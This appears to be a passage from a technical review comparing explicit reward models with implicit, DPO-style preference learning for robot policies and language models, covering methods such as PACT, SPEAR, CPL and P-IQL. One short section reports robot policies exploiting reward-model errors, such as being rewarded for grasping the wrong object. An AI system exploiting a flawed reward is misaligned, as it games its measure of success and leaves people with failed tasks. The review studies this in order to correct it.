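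Separate axes had a clearer benefit when the robot had to combine behaviours. In another simulation, the recordings showed a robot placing a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. The freeform policy could place it quickly on the right peg, taking about 253 steps, while the single-preference policies took more than 390. Each per-axis label took a little over half as long to collect as a single overall preference, because an annotator who has watched two videos can answer several questions about them.

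### Exploited rewards and misjudged progress

A robot policy can exploit a reward model's errors, just as a language model can. In the practice runs, RoboReward often gave the highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object. The system then ended the attempt and counted it as a success, and reinforcement learning made the mistake more likely. Training Robometer on videos paired with the wrong instructions targets this error directly.

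Reward models can also misjudge when a robot makes progress. When a robot carried a marker to a pen holder and then dropped it, Robometer's progress estimate fell sharply, but RoboReward's stayed high. Torne and colleagues found that on the table-setting task, the reward learned from overall preferences rose steeply near the end of an attempt, even though the robot had not just completed any part of the task. An algorithm that relies on the scores of single steps would then reinforce the wrong actions.

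Better training won't remove every such error. A camera can't show how firmly a gripper holds an object, so a video model may detect a weak grasp only after the object falls. Liang and colleagues also warn that Robometer may miss rare kinds of failure, and that using only a few frames makes it hard to keep track of particular events in a long task.

Even a correct success signal can reward mistakes when people help the robot. If an arm drifts away from a slot and an operator takes over and completes the insertion, ordinary reinforcement learning credits every earlier step for the success, including the drift. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT to correct this. PACT treats each takeover as a preference for the operator's action over the one the policy would have taken.

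PACT uses a small progress model, trained on 20 demonstrations, to find where the attempt began to go wrong. It then compares the values $Q$ that the *critic*, a network that estimates the value of each action, gives to the policy's action and the operator's. If the policy's action has the higher value, PACT subtracts the difference from the training targets for the faulty stretch. For example, if the values are 0.8 and 0.6, it subtracts 0.2 at the end of the stretch but only 0.01 at the beginning, where the robot may not yet have done anything wrong.

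The preference also trains the policy directly, by pulling its average action towards the operator's and pushing it away from the rejected one. Liu and colleagues avoided a loss based on log-probabilities because it becomes unstable as the policy grows more certain. For an action with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference in log-probability is

$$\log\pi(a^+|s)-\log\pi(a^-|s)=\frac{d_-^2-d_+^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

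where $d_+$ and $d_-$ are the distances of the preferred and rejected actions from the policy's average. With $d_+=0.3$ and $d_-=0.1$, the difference is $-1$ when $\sigma=0.2$ and $-100$ when $\sigma=0.02$, although the average action has not moved. The policies in the original tests of contrastive preference learning avoided this by keeping their noise fixed.

On five tasks with a physical arm, PACT succeeded 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, the same kind of training without these corrections. Operators controlled the robot for 32% of the steps instead of 47%, and average training time fell from 81 to 63 minutes. On an insertion task, the full method reached 90% success after half an hour. It reached 80% without the direct preference loss and 60% without the correction to the critic. In this one test, the preferences helped more when they corrected estimated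 values than when they trained the policy directly. But the correction also relies on the progress model, so the two versions did not have the same information.

### When a vision-language model supplies the labels

Human labels are slow to collect, and many robot projects now ask a vision-language model to choose between two attempts. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such labels are wrong by asking five models which of two images from the same demonstration showed more progress. The models could also decline to answer. The table averages the results over the MetaWorld tasks with data for each gap between images.

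| Frames between the images | Declined to answer | Correct when they answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

The labels are very accurate when the images clearly differ, but not much better than guessing when they are almost identical. When an earlier prompt showed both images together, the models tended to choose the second one and sometimes attributed details of one image to the other, so the researchers had the model describe each image separately before comparing them.

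SPEAR trains a small network to predict whether the vision-language model will answer a question about a pair, and submits only pairs that are both answerable and informative for the reward model. On a drawer-opening task, it reached 30% success after 960 questions, while RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that picks pairs at random, needed 1,640. SPEAR used 676 usable answers and RL-VLM-F used 729, so SPEAR needed fewer questions mainly because it avoided ones the model would not answer.

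Early in training, a robot that moves at random produces nothing worth comparing. SPEAR therefore starts with a rough reward that a vision-language model writes as code, such as one based on the distance to a handle, and later switches to a reward learned from preferences. SPEAR averaged 88.9% success on six MetaWorld tasks, compared with 65.1% for RL-VLM-F. Much of this gain comes from better exploration. In a separate drawer test with simulated labels, adding the rough starting reward and periods of random movement raised success from 25% to 88%. PEBBLE averaged only 51.4% on the six tasks with labels from the simulator's true reward, which also suggests that accurate labels alone are not enough.

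Wu and colleagues then trained a physical robot from scratch on three tasks, using 500 to 720 comparisons per task. The learned reward alone did not make practice safe. Unrestricted exploration could make the arm push too hard on a handle, so they limited its workspace and added a small penalty for movements that an obstacle blocked. SPEAR's comparisons use single images, which can show how far a drawer is open but not how roughly the robot opened it.

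Labels from one model can also contradict each other. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate robot videos and answers to questions about them from 1 to 5, and also compare them in pairs. In 20.15% of the pairs, the model chose the item it had rated lower. Training a reward model on both kinds of label would push its scores for those pairs in opposite directions.

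Their remedy assumes that the comparisons are right and changes the ratings as little as possible until no rating contradicts a comparison. Suppose three attempts, ordered from worst to best by the comparisons, have ratings of 2, 4 and 3. The method replaces the last two ratings with their average, 3.5, and rounds both up to 4. This removes every reversal, partly because a tie does not count as one, even though the comparisons rank the third attempt above the second.

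A model with 4 billion parameters scored 77.96 out of 100 after training on the corrected data, 77.09 after training on the raw data, and 67.83 with RoboReward's original training. Most of the improvement over RoboReward therefore came from adding comparisons and questions about the videos. The correction mainly made the model more consistent, with its ratings and comparisons agreeing 71.9% of the time instead of 64.8%. Wang and colleagues prove that if the comparisons are right, the correction brings ratings closer to the truth before rounding. But GPT-5-mini's comparisons matched human labels only about 82% of the time on the test set, so some corrections probably make a good rating worse. The reward was tested in use only for generating videos of robot tasks, not for controlling a robot. Judges preferred its results to RoboReward's in about 69% of 68 comparisons.

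### Is there a direct comparison with DPO?

None of these studies includes a DPO-style policy trained on the same preferences as its reward model. There appears to be no published comparison of this kind for a large pretrained vision-language-action model. The closest is the simulated test by Rho and colleagues, which used smaller diffusion policies and had mixed results.

Gains from separate studies can't substitute for a direct comparison of the two kinds of method. In the FlowPRO study, the implicit method had room to improve on imitation alone by only about 15 points. Behaviour cloning averaged 31% on the tasks of Torne and colleagues, so their explicit method had far more room to improve. FlowPRO also learned from corrected movements, while the annotators in the study by Torne and colleagues only compared videos.

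The single-preference experiments of Torne and colleagues could support a fair comparison of explicit and implicit rewards. They start from π0.5, which FlowPRO has tuned with an implicit reward, and include more than a thousand overall preferences for each of three tasks. Researchers could train an implicit-reward policy on the same pairs and give both methods the same number of new attempts. The pairs would need care, because DPO assumes a shared starting state, and two attempts at setting a table may begin with the objects in different places.

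## Where do the language and robot results disagree, and what besides data could explain it?

In language models, explicit reward models usually rank unfamiliar answers better than implicit ones, and online training against them usually gives a slightly better model. Most robot studies published after contrastive preference learning (CPL) also favoured explicit reward models, although CPL, an implicit method, beat a reward-model baseline on most tasks in its original tests. The two domains therefore disagree less than CPL's original result suggests. Some of the conflicts can be explained by differences in measurement, optimisers, labels and how hard it is to collect new attempts. None of these differences explains why the ranking of the same two robot methods reversed on the same six tasks.

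### The comparisons side by side

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers eight simulated MetaWorld robot tasks with 500 comparisons each. An ordinary reward model followed by implicit Q-learning averaged 40% success. Two methods without a separate reward model did worse, with inverse preference learning averaging 24% and the method of An and colleagues 15%. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tuned OpenVLA to pick up and place simulated objects. PPO, using new attempts scored by the simulator's own reward, did better than DPO, which used recorded attempts ranked by that reward.

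| Domain | Study | Measure | Source of labels | Explicit baseline | Offline or online | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Lin and colleagues | Ranking of unfamiliar answers | GPT-4 or people | Reward model | Offline, no policy trained | Explicit, by 3 points |
| Language | Razin and colleagues | Ranking accuracy | GPT-4, or correct and incorrect solutions | Reward model | Offline, no policy trained | Explicit on reworded chat, implicit in several new domains |
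| Language | Chen and colleagues | Agreement with GPT-4o | GPT-4o for the test pairs | Reward model | No policy trained with the explicit reward | Implicit |
| Language | Swamy and colleagues | Win rate of summaries | People | Reward model that labels new answers | Explicit online, implicit offline | Explicit, by about 6 points |
| Robots | *Contrastive Preference Learning*, MetaWorld | Task success | Computed regret | P-IQL | Both offline | CPL, in 18 of 24 cases |
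| Robots | *Contrastive Preference Learning*, walking | Benchmark score | People | P-IQL, Preference Transformer | Both offline | Split |
| Robots | *Listwise Reward Estimation* | Task success | Simulator's reward | Reward model and implicit Q-learning | Both offline | Explicit |
| Robots | Cho and colleagues | Task success | Computed regret | P-IQL | Both offline | P-IQL over CPL in 23 of 24 cases, but implicit PPL over both on average |
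| Robots | Taranovic and colleagues | Task success | Best policy's log-probabilities | P-IQL, Preference Transformer | Both offline | Explicit |
| Robots | Rho and colleagues | Change in behaviour, task success | Measured criteria such as time | Reward model and PPO | Both online | Split |
| Robots | Liu, Gao and colleagues | Task performance | Simulator's reward | PPO on that reward, with no learned reward model | PPO online, DPO offline | PPO |

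Every robot result in the table comes from a simulator. The studies on physical robots, including GRAPE, FlowPRO and Robometer, did not train both kinds of reward on the same preferences.

The conflict between the domains comes mainly from the MetaWorld tests in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. For language, *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) rates RLHF's generalisation to unfamiliar data as strong and describes weaker generalisation as the trade-off for DPO's simpler training. The robot results also conflict with each other. P-IQL lost to CPL in 18 of 24 combinations of task and data, but beat it in 23 of 24 when Cho and colleagues made new recordings for the same tasks.

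The language results also conflict with each other. DPO matched or beat PPO in its original tests but trailed it slightly in later ones. Explicit rewards usually lead in ranking, but the table includes two exceptions.

The choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm can explain one apparent conflict over vision-language-action models. Liu, Gao and colleagues found that PPO did better than DPO, whereas Liu found that GRPO gained less than DPO. Liu, Gao and colleagues also found that GRPO did consistently worse than PPO. They suspect that GRPO's group average is unreliable for robots because each action changes the situation for later actions.

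### Ranking accuracy and task success

Many language studies report only ranking accuracy, while robot studies mostly report whether the robot completed its task. A reward can rank every pair correctly and still lead to the wrong choice. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 1, 5 and 10, and a learned reward scores them 4, 5 and 5.1, which keeps them in the right order. A robot must choose between a safe action that always leads to the middle outcome and a gamble that is equally likely to lead to the best or the worst. The gamble is better under the true reward, averaging 5.5 against 5. Under the learned reward it averages only 4.55, so a policy trained on that reward chooses the safe action.

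Task success can also be a poor measure of the reward. *Listwise Reward Estimation* avoids the D4RL benchmark because a policy can score well there even when trained on a wrong reward. One likely reason is that offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recordings, which may already contain good behaviour. The human-preference results for CPL came from D4RL, so they are weak evidence about which method learned the better reward.

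The difference in measurement could explain how explicit rewards can rank language answers better while CPL produces better robot policies. It can't explain why two studies ranked P-IQL and CPL in opposite orders, since both measured success on the same tasks. It also can't explain the results of Swamy and colleagues, who compared finished language models and found that online training with an explicit reward did better.

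### Is the optimiser at fault?

RLHF for language models usually treats a whole answer as one action with one score. A robot policy takes many actions in sequence, and reinforcement learning has to work out which of them caused the result. According to *Contrastive Preference Learning*, estimates of value and the policy's gradient become noisier over longer sequences, and the KL penalty is less stable with continuous actions. The paper's method, CPL, avoids the reinforcement-learning stage, so it could outperform an explicit method even if both learned equally good rewards.

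One way to test this is to keep the optimiser and change the reward. In the MetaWorld tests of *Listwise Reward Estimation*, implicit Q-learning averaged 86% success with the simulator's true reward and 40% with the ordinary learned reward. A third reward, learned from ranked lists of segments with a different scoring function, reached 75%. Most of the drop in success therefore came from errors in the reward, although a better optimiser might have succeeded more often despite them. On the task of pressing a button behind a wall, the reward from ranked lists beat the true one by 79% to 56%, so a learned reward can evidently be easier to optimise than the reward it approximates.

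Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, report a similar test on two tasks for a simulated walking robot. They first trained a policy on recordings without rewards, in such a way that a single vector $z$ tells it which task to perform. Any reward function can be turned into such a vector by the formula

$$z=\mathbb{E}\big[B(s,a)\,r(s,a)\big],$$

where $B(s,a)$ is a pretrained representation of a state and action. With the policy held fixed, a vector calculated from a preference-trained reward gave much lower returns than one calculated from the true reward. The learned scores bunched together in the middle of the range, much like the 4, 5 and 5.1 in the example above.

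They address this by searching for $z$ directly from the preferences. The derivation assumes a reward of the form $\langle B(s,a),\psi\rangle$, with learned weights $\psi$, although they describe the method as doing without a reward model. This reward resembles the linear head of an explicit language reward model, and under their assumptions $z$ and $\psi$ are the same vector. The method's success is therefore not evidence for a policy-based implicit reward.

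The opposite test is to change the optimiser. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces APPO, which uses a deliberately pessimistic value function. Training lowers the value of the policy's actions relative to the recorded ones, while a penalty keeps the rewards implied by the value function roughly consistent with how the learned reward compares recorded segments. This should stop the policy from exploiting actions that the reward model overrates. The table gives success rates in per cent, and both learned rewards were trained on 500 comparisons.

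| Task | Implicit Q-learning, true reward | Implicit Q-learning, learned reward | APPO, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button from above | 88 | 10 | 54 |
| Press button behind wall | 56 | 0.3 | 64 |
| Close box | 93 | 29 | 18 |
| Turn dial | 75 | 61 | 81 |
| Sweep | 98 | 87 | 27 |
| Sweep into hole | 79 | 28 | 24 |
| Open drawer | 100 | 98 | 88 |
| Average | 84 | 45 | 51 |

Changing the optimiser made a modest difference on average, but on individual tasks it raised or lowered success by as much as 64 points. An implicit method that beats P-IQL might therefore still lose to another way of using an explicit reward.

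PPO doesn't always fail on long horizons either. Liu, Gao and colleagues made it work on OpenVLA by using one large network for both the policy and its value estimate. A separate network for the value estimate gave similar rewards but trained 35% more slowly and used 81.3 GB of memory instead of 44.4 GB.

Optimisation problems probably explain part of CPL's original lead, especially since P-IQL caught up when image shifts seemed to improve its value estimates. They don't explain CPL's later losses to P-IQL, which still relied on reinforcement learning in those studies. The new recordings may have made values easier to estimate, but nobody has tested that separately. Optimisation problems are also irrelevant to the ranking studies in language, which train no policy on the reward.

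### Computed labels and human labels

In most of the robot tests, a program computed the labels from a known reward or a trained expert. These labels avoid human inconsistency, but they depend on what the program measures. Liu, Gao and colleagues ranked attempts by a reward for reaching certain stages of the task. If two attempts both grasp the object and then drop it, this reward can't show which came closer to success, though a person watching might notice. The researchers suggest this is one reason DPO did worse than PPO. GRAPE's richer scoring might have given DPO more to learn from.

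Labels could also favour a method by matching its assumptions, as the regret labels in CPL's original tests may have done. But CPL later lost to P-IQL on similar labels used by Cho and colleagues and by Taranovic and colleagues. The labels in *Listwise Reward Estimation* came from the simulator's reward, which suits methods that add up rewards. Inverse preference learning and the ordinary reward model both do this, yet inverse preference learning lost to the ordinary reward model on five of the eight tasks.

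CPL has not regained its lead with human labels. Its results on the walking robots were mixed, and P-IQL did better on both tasks for which Taranovic and colleagues collected human choices. Computed labels may therefore explain some of DPO's trouble with OpenVLA and some of CPL's initial success, but they don't explain why other methods later outperformed CPL. They also can't explain why explicit reward models rank answers better in language, because both kinds of reward model were trained on the same labels in those studies.

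### The cost of a new attempt

A language model can write thousands of new answers, and a reward model can score them without human supervision. Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 answers for each prompt. On a physical robot, every attempt happens in real time, and someone usually has to put the objects back before the next one.

The FlowPRO experiments of Wu and colleagues give an idea of how long robot trials take. Average completion times ranged from 17 to 58 seconds, depending on the task and method. The main comparison had 40 combinations of task, starting policy and method, with 300 trials each. These 12,000 trials averaged about 33 seconds, for a total of roughly 109 hours of movement, not counting the time to reset the scene. All of them were for evaluation rather than training. At the same pace, 25 attempts from a single starting position would take about 14 minutes, plus the time for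 25 resets.

Reinforcement learning can need far more. PPO used 3.84 million extra simulator steps in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. At ten steps a second, a physical arm would have to move continuously for about 107 hours to complete one such training run. Simulation avoids wear on the robot and the need for human supervision, but it still takes computing time. The main PPO runs of Liu, Gao and colleagues needed about 42 hours on one A100 GPU. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for ways to combine PPO with supervised tuning, because PPO can make a vision-language-action model more robust but needs much more resources for training.

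The cost of collecting new samples on robots helps explain why researchers usually test explicit rewards online in language and offline on robots. Most of the robot comparisons keep both methods offline, so explicit rewards lose the advantage they often get from new samples in language. The exception is the comparison of PPO with DPO on OpenVLA, where Liu, Gao and colleagues also blame DPO's weaker result on the mismatch between the recordings and what the robot encounters when it acts.

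But new attempts don't guarantee better results, since PPO beat CPL in only three of twelve state-based comparisons despite all its extra steps. The resources needed for new attempts also don't affect ranking accuracy or explain the reversal between CPL and P-IQL, which both trained offline.

Some physical robots learn from new attempts in a reasonable amount of time. The Robometer runs improved a pretrained policy within 45 minutes, so the time required is less of an obstacle when the policy already succeeds on some attempts.

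### Would the token-level weakness carry over to robots?

Razin and colleagues argue that implicit rewards rank responses less accurately because they depend on particular tokens. The same could happen in a robot policy that outputs action tokens. OpenVLA replaces the 256 least-used tokens in its language model's vocabulary with action bins. Bins 140 and 141, for example, represent almost the same movement, but each has its own row of output weights.

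Suppose the policy gives bins 140 and 141 a probability of 0.4 each and bin 100 a probability of 0.2, and that 140 is preferred to 100 in the training data. As in the earlier example with "yes" and "certainly", one step raises the score of the preferred token by $\varepsilon$ and lowers the score of the rejected one by the same amount, with the rest of the network frozen. The log-probability of bin 140 then rises by $0.8\varepsilon$, while that of bin 141 falls by $0.2\varepsilon$. The implicit reward therefore falls for a movement that is nearly identical to the preferred one.

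An explicit reward model could avoid this if its hidden representations place neighbouring bins close together. The problem may also be milder than in language, because with only 256 bins a policy will encounter few tokens that are absent from its training pairs. The implicit reward did well on the Hamiltonian-cycle test, where the answers also had a small vocabulary.

For continuous actions, the argument as proved does not apply, because there are no separate tokens. Take a policy that predicts an average action $\mu$ with Gaussian noise of fixed size $\sigma$. If training moves the average by a small amount $\delta$, the log-probability of any other action $\bar a$ changes by about

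$$\Delta\log\pi(\bar a|s)\approx\frac{\delta(\bar a-\mu)}{\sigma^2}.$$

If a policy's average action starts at 0, the preferred action is 0.10 and the rejected one is −0.10, training moves the average upwards. This makes an unseen action of 0.11 more likely and one of −0.11 less likely, as it should. The likelihoods of nearby actions change together, but those of neighbouring tokens may not. A flow-matching policy has no such simple formula, and the collapse in the FlowPRO experiments shows that continuous policies can also fail in other ways.

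All of this is inferred from the mathematics, not from results on robots. A direct test would train both kinds of reward from one OpenVLA checkpoint on the same pairs, then check their rankings after shifting the test actions by a bin or two. If the inference is right, implicit rewards are at a disadvantage in language that most of the simulated robot policies avoid, which would fit CPL's original success. It would not explain why CPL and other implicit methods later lost to explicit ones with continuous actions. For OpenVLA, it would give DPO another disadvantage, but PPO also had access to new attempts and the simulator's own reward, which could be enough to explain the OpenVLA result.

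## Can pretraining data explain the difference?

The amount of pretraining explains little of the difference between implicit and explicit rewards. Language models have far more pretraining than robot policies, yet in language, explicit rewards usually rank unfamiliar answers better than implicit ones. On the six MetaWorld tasks, CPL beat P-IQL in one study and lost to it in another, even though neither study gave either method a large pretrained model. The gap in ranking accuracy may narrow in larger language models, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

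### The data-abundance hypothesis

Implicit rewards might need more data than explicit ones. An implicit reward comes from the policy's own probabilities, so it could be unreliable in a policy with little training and improve with more pretraining and more preference pairs. No published paper appears to propose this as the reason results differ between language models and robots. Lin and colleagues come closest, noting that the quality of an implicit reward depends on the language model's ability to generate text and may suffer when the model's representations suit the task poorly, for instance because of its training data.

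If the hypothesis is right, implicit rewards should compare better with explicit ones in language than in robotics. Within either domain, the explicit reward's lead should shrink as the policy gets more pretraining or as the number of preference pairs grows, which the next section covers. More pretraining may well improve performance with both rewards, so tests of its effect should measure the gap between them.

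### How much pretraining each domain has

The Pythia models, the oldest language models in these comparisons, were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Meta reports up to 9 trillion tokens for the small Llama 3.2 models, and Alibaba reports 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 and 36 trillion for its 2025 successor, Qwen3.

Robot data is usually measured in episodes or hours. Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from many laboratories, has just over a million episodes, and OpenVLA was trained on about 970,000 of them. The company Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of robot data for π0. Another company, Generalist, reported using 270,000 hours for its GEN-0 model in November 2025, so the largest private collections are growing quickly.

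Hours of robot data can be compared with tokens of text only through a rough conversion. If a robot takes ten actions a second and each action consists of seven values, as in OpenVLA, ten thousand hours contain about 2.5 billion action values. Qwen3's training text contains about 14,000 times as many tokens. For 270,000 hours, the ratio is still about 500. Successive robot actions also tend to be more alike than successive words, so the difference in useful information is probably larger.

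Most of the robot policies in the comparisons had much less pretraining than this. In the original MetaWorld tests, CPL had no pretraining beyond behaviour cloning on recordings of both successful and failed attempts at the same task. According to the hypothesis, an implicit reward should do especially badly under these conditions, but CPL won most of the comparisons. P-IQL's later wins fit the hypothesis better. But the policies in those studies had no large-scale pretraining either, so a difference in pretraining can't have reversed the result.

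### Pretraining helps both kinds of reward

One argument for the hypothesis is that a well-pretrained policy already gives sensible behaviour a reasonable probability, so preference tuning has less to change. The optimal policy in DPO multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose that good answers have a reward 0.5 higher than all the others, that $\beta = 0.1$, and that the reference policy produces a good answer with probability $p$. After ideal tuning, this probability becomes

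$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{5}}{p\,e^{5} + 1 - p}.$$

If $p$ is 0.1, tuning raises it to about 0.94. If $p$ is 0.0001, tuning raises it to only about 0.015.

DPO benefits from this, but so does RLHF, which has the same optimal policy. RLHF may depend more on good pretraining, because its policy has to produce a good answer before reinforcement learning can make that answer more likely. That takes about ten attempts on average when the probability $p$ of a good answer is 0.1, and about 10,000 when it is 0.0001. Offline DPO can learn from a good answer in its data even if the policy would almost never have written it.

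Pretraining also improves the hidden representations, and an explicit reward depends on these directly. In the one-token case of Razin and colleagues, better representations help only the explicit reward, which eventually ranks every pair correctly that the *max-margin separator* $u^*$ ranks correctly. This is the shortest vector that satisfies

$$\langle u, h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\rangle \ge 1$$

for every training pair, so it separates preferred from rejected answers as widely as possible for its length.

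Razin and colleagues calculated this vector for the small models in their paraphrase test, using representations from before any reward training. It ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly in the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them in the models that had only been pretrained. The pretrained networks therefore already separated agreement from disagreement, even in words that were not in the training pairs, and training the explicit reward only required finding the right direction.

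Implicit rewards also benefit from good representations when the prompt changes and the answers stay the same. In the same test, the implicit reward ranked the original answers perfectly on 40 new prompts. Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li that implicit rewards can generalise well in this situation.

When the words of the answer change, better pretraining can work against the implicit reward. For two different tokens $y$ and $\bar y$ in the same context, the effect on $\bar y$ of raising $y$ is proportional to

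$$\rho = \sum_v \pi(v)^2 - \pi(y) - \pi(\bar y),$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. In the earlier example, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.3, and "no" and "never" 0.1 each. Raising "yes" therefore affects "certainly" with a coefficient of $0.36 - 0.8 = -0.44$. Lowering "no" gives back 0.04, which leaves the fall of 0.40 found before. A model that knew nothing and spread its probability evenly over 1,000 words would have a coefficient of −0.001 for each, and the two effects would cancel. The better model lowers "certainly" because it has learned that "certainly" is a likely alternative to "yes".

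In this example "never" falls by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same, but this isn't guaranteed for longer answers. Although the calculation leaves out changes to the hidden representations, it gives no reason to expect that more pretraining alone would remove an implicit reward's sensitivity to particular words.

### Does the gap narrow in language models with more pretraining?

A first check is to look at the three models that Lin and colleagues compared. For each source of training pairs, the table shows how many percentage points more accurate the explicit reward was than the implicit one on unfamiliar sources.

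| Model | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.0 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The explicit reward's lead was less than half as large in Gemma-7B as in Gemma-2B, and it was smaller for every training source. On familiar data, the explicit reward went from about 1 point ahead in Gemma-2B to about 1 point behind in Gemma-7B. Google trained Gemma-7B on about 6 trillion tokens and Gemma-2B on about 3 trillion, so the hypothesis predicts a smaller lead in Gemma-7B.

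Mistral-7B is about as large as Gemma-7B, but its gap is nearly as wide as Gemma-2B's, which doesn't fit an explanation based on size. We can't tell whether it fits the data-abundance hypothesis, because its developer has not published a token count. Lin and colleagues also chose their training settings on the two Gemma models and reused them for Mistral, which may have hurt one of its rewards more than the other. They acknowledge that they could not control for pretraining because the data behind all three models is private. The Gemma results are uncertain too. With Chatbot Arena as the training source, the explicit reward's accuracy in Gemma-7B had a standard deviation of 3.1 points over three runs, about three times its lead over the implicit reward.

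The Pythia models help separate the effects of size and data because their developers trained every size on the same text. In the summarisation experiments of Swamy and colleagues, the explicit reward gave held-out human choices a likelihood 0.067 higher than DPO's implicit reward did in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and 0.065 higher in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Doubling the size without adding data left the gap almost unchanged. In the Gemma models, size and data grew together and the gap narrowed. Together, the two results weakly favour data over size as the cause, but the studies used different measures and the Pythia models differ less in size than the Gemma models do.

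Razin and colleagues tested more models in their chat experiments. They trained six models on UltraFeedback, with three runs each, then compared the two rewards and counted a difference of less than 1 point as a tie.

| Test answers | Explicit ahead | Tie | Implicit ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrased | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Translated into French | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| Translated into Spanish | 16 | 2 | 0 |
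| RewardBench code | 0 | 5 | 13 |

According to their developers, these models were pretrained on between about 2 trillion tokens (Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters) and 18 trillion (the Qwen2.5 models). No amount of pretraining in this range removed the explicit reward's lead on paraphrases, though a count of wins can't show whether the lead shrank with more pretraining. The implicit reward led on code almost as consistently, so the winner depended more on the kind of test than on the model.

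The hand-written paraphrase test, in which the implicit reward put nearly every pair in the wrong order, covers the widest range of pretraining. Its accuracy of about 0.02 is an average over Pythia-1B, two versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Since accuracy can't be negative, none of the four can have scored above about 0.09. Qwen-2.5 had roughly 60 times as much pretraining text as Pythia and still failed. The test's wording made it unusually hard for an implicit reward, but if more pretraining were the main remedy, an increase that large should have made a visible difference.

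Pythia also includes 154 checkpoints from each model's training, which make a cleaner experiment possible. Researchers could train both kinds of reward model from an early, a middle and a late checkpoint on the same preference pairs. Only the amount of pretraining would change between checkpoints, since the network's size and design would stay fixed.

### Pretraining for explicit rewards in control

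Robot studies have tested pretraining mostly in methods with an explicit reward. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, have the robot explore for 10,000 steps before anyone compares its behaviour, because random movement gives people little to judge. The robot receives a reward for reaching unfamiliar states,

$$r^{\mathrm{int}}(s) = \log\|s - s^{(k)}\|,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state among those it has already visited. A state ten times as far from its neighbours earns about 2.3 more. The robot then has varied behaviour to show, and the usual cycle of comparisons and reinforcement learning begins.

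In the main tests, a simulated teacher labeled pairs of clips by comparing their true rewards. On a four-legged walking task with 1,400 comparisons, early exploration made learning faster and raised the final performance. It also helped on the four-legged robot and a two-legged walker when the researchers added it to a PPO version of Christiano and colleagues' method. With people as teachers, PEBBLE needed only 50 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot a backflip.

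In this kind of pretraining, the robot only explores its own simulator for a short time, so it gains no outside knowledge. The pretraining helps the explicit reward mainly by making the early comparisons more informative. An implicit method could learn from the same comparisons, so the result isn't evidence that either kind of reward is better.

Hejna and Sadigh pretrained the reward model itself in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022). They used *meta-learning* on preferences from earlier tasks to find starting weights that adapt quickly to a new task. A few new comparisons were then enough to adapt the model. They report that this cut the feedback needed during training on MetaWorld tasks by a factor of 20. Knowledge from other tasks can therefore replace many preference pairs when the reward is explicit. The study did not include an implicit reward, which might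 also have benefited from the earlier tasks.

### Knowledge of images and knowledge of actions

In language, both kinds of reward start from the same pretrained network, which has already learned to predict the tokens whose probabilities the implicit reward uses. In robotics, however, most of a vision-language-action model's knowledge comes from web images and text, which contain no motor commands.

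If a robot has to close a drawer, an explicit reward model mostly needs to tell an open drawer from a closed one. A vision-language model can often do this because its pretraining data includes many drawers. An implicit reward also requires the policy to assign sensible probabilities to particular arm movements, which it can learn only from robot data. OpenVLA is a clear example because its action bins use rarely used tokens that its network had learned very little about from text pretraining.

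The training data for Robometer, the general reward model of Liang and colleagues, includes human videos from home kitchens and paired recordings of people and robots doing the same tasks. As described earlier, a smaller network without vision-language pretraining learned almost nothing from the same training.

Implicit rewards also benefit from vision-language pretraining, because it helps a policy recognise objects and follow instructions, and the policy's action probabilities depend on both. But if explicit rewards on robots gain more from web data than implicit ones do, larger vision-language models should widen the explicit reward's lead. Under the data-abundance hypothesis, the lead should narrow only if robot data grows as well.

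Even with a pretrained policy, DPO does not match every alternative. *WMPO* (2025) compared three ways of tuning a vision-language-action model with the same number of real attempts. Its own method trains the policy inside a *world model*, a learned simulation of the robot's surroundings, and uses a reward model to classify each simulated attempt as a success or failure. The baselines were online GRPO and offline DPO on pairs of successful and failed attempts. With 128 real attempts, the world-model method scored 9.8 percentage points higher than the better baseline. As the number of real attempts grew, the world-model method kept improving, while DPO levelled off.

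The paper attributes DPO's plateau to its reuse of fixed data, and DPO did lack the advantage of simulated attempts. The reward model also learned to detect success, with an F1 score above 0.95, rather than learning from preferences. The result is therefore little evidence about the effect of the reward's form, and the experiment did not vary the amount of pretraining.

PrefPI comes closest to testing the effect of a policy's earlier data. Its implicit reward changed a robot's carrying height more when the starting policy had learned from more varied demonstrations, but increasing the number of demonstrations did not have this effect. Rho and colleagues did not repeat the test with an explicit reward.

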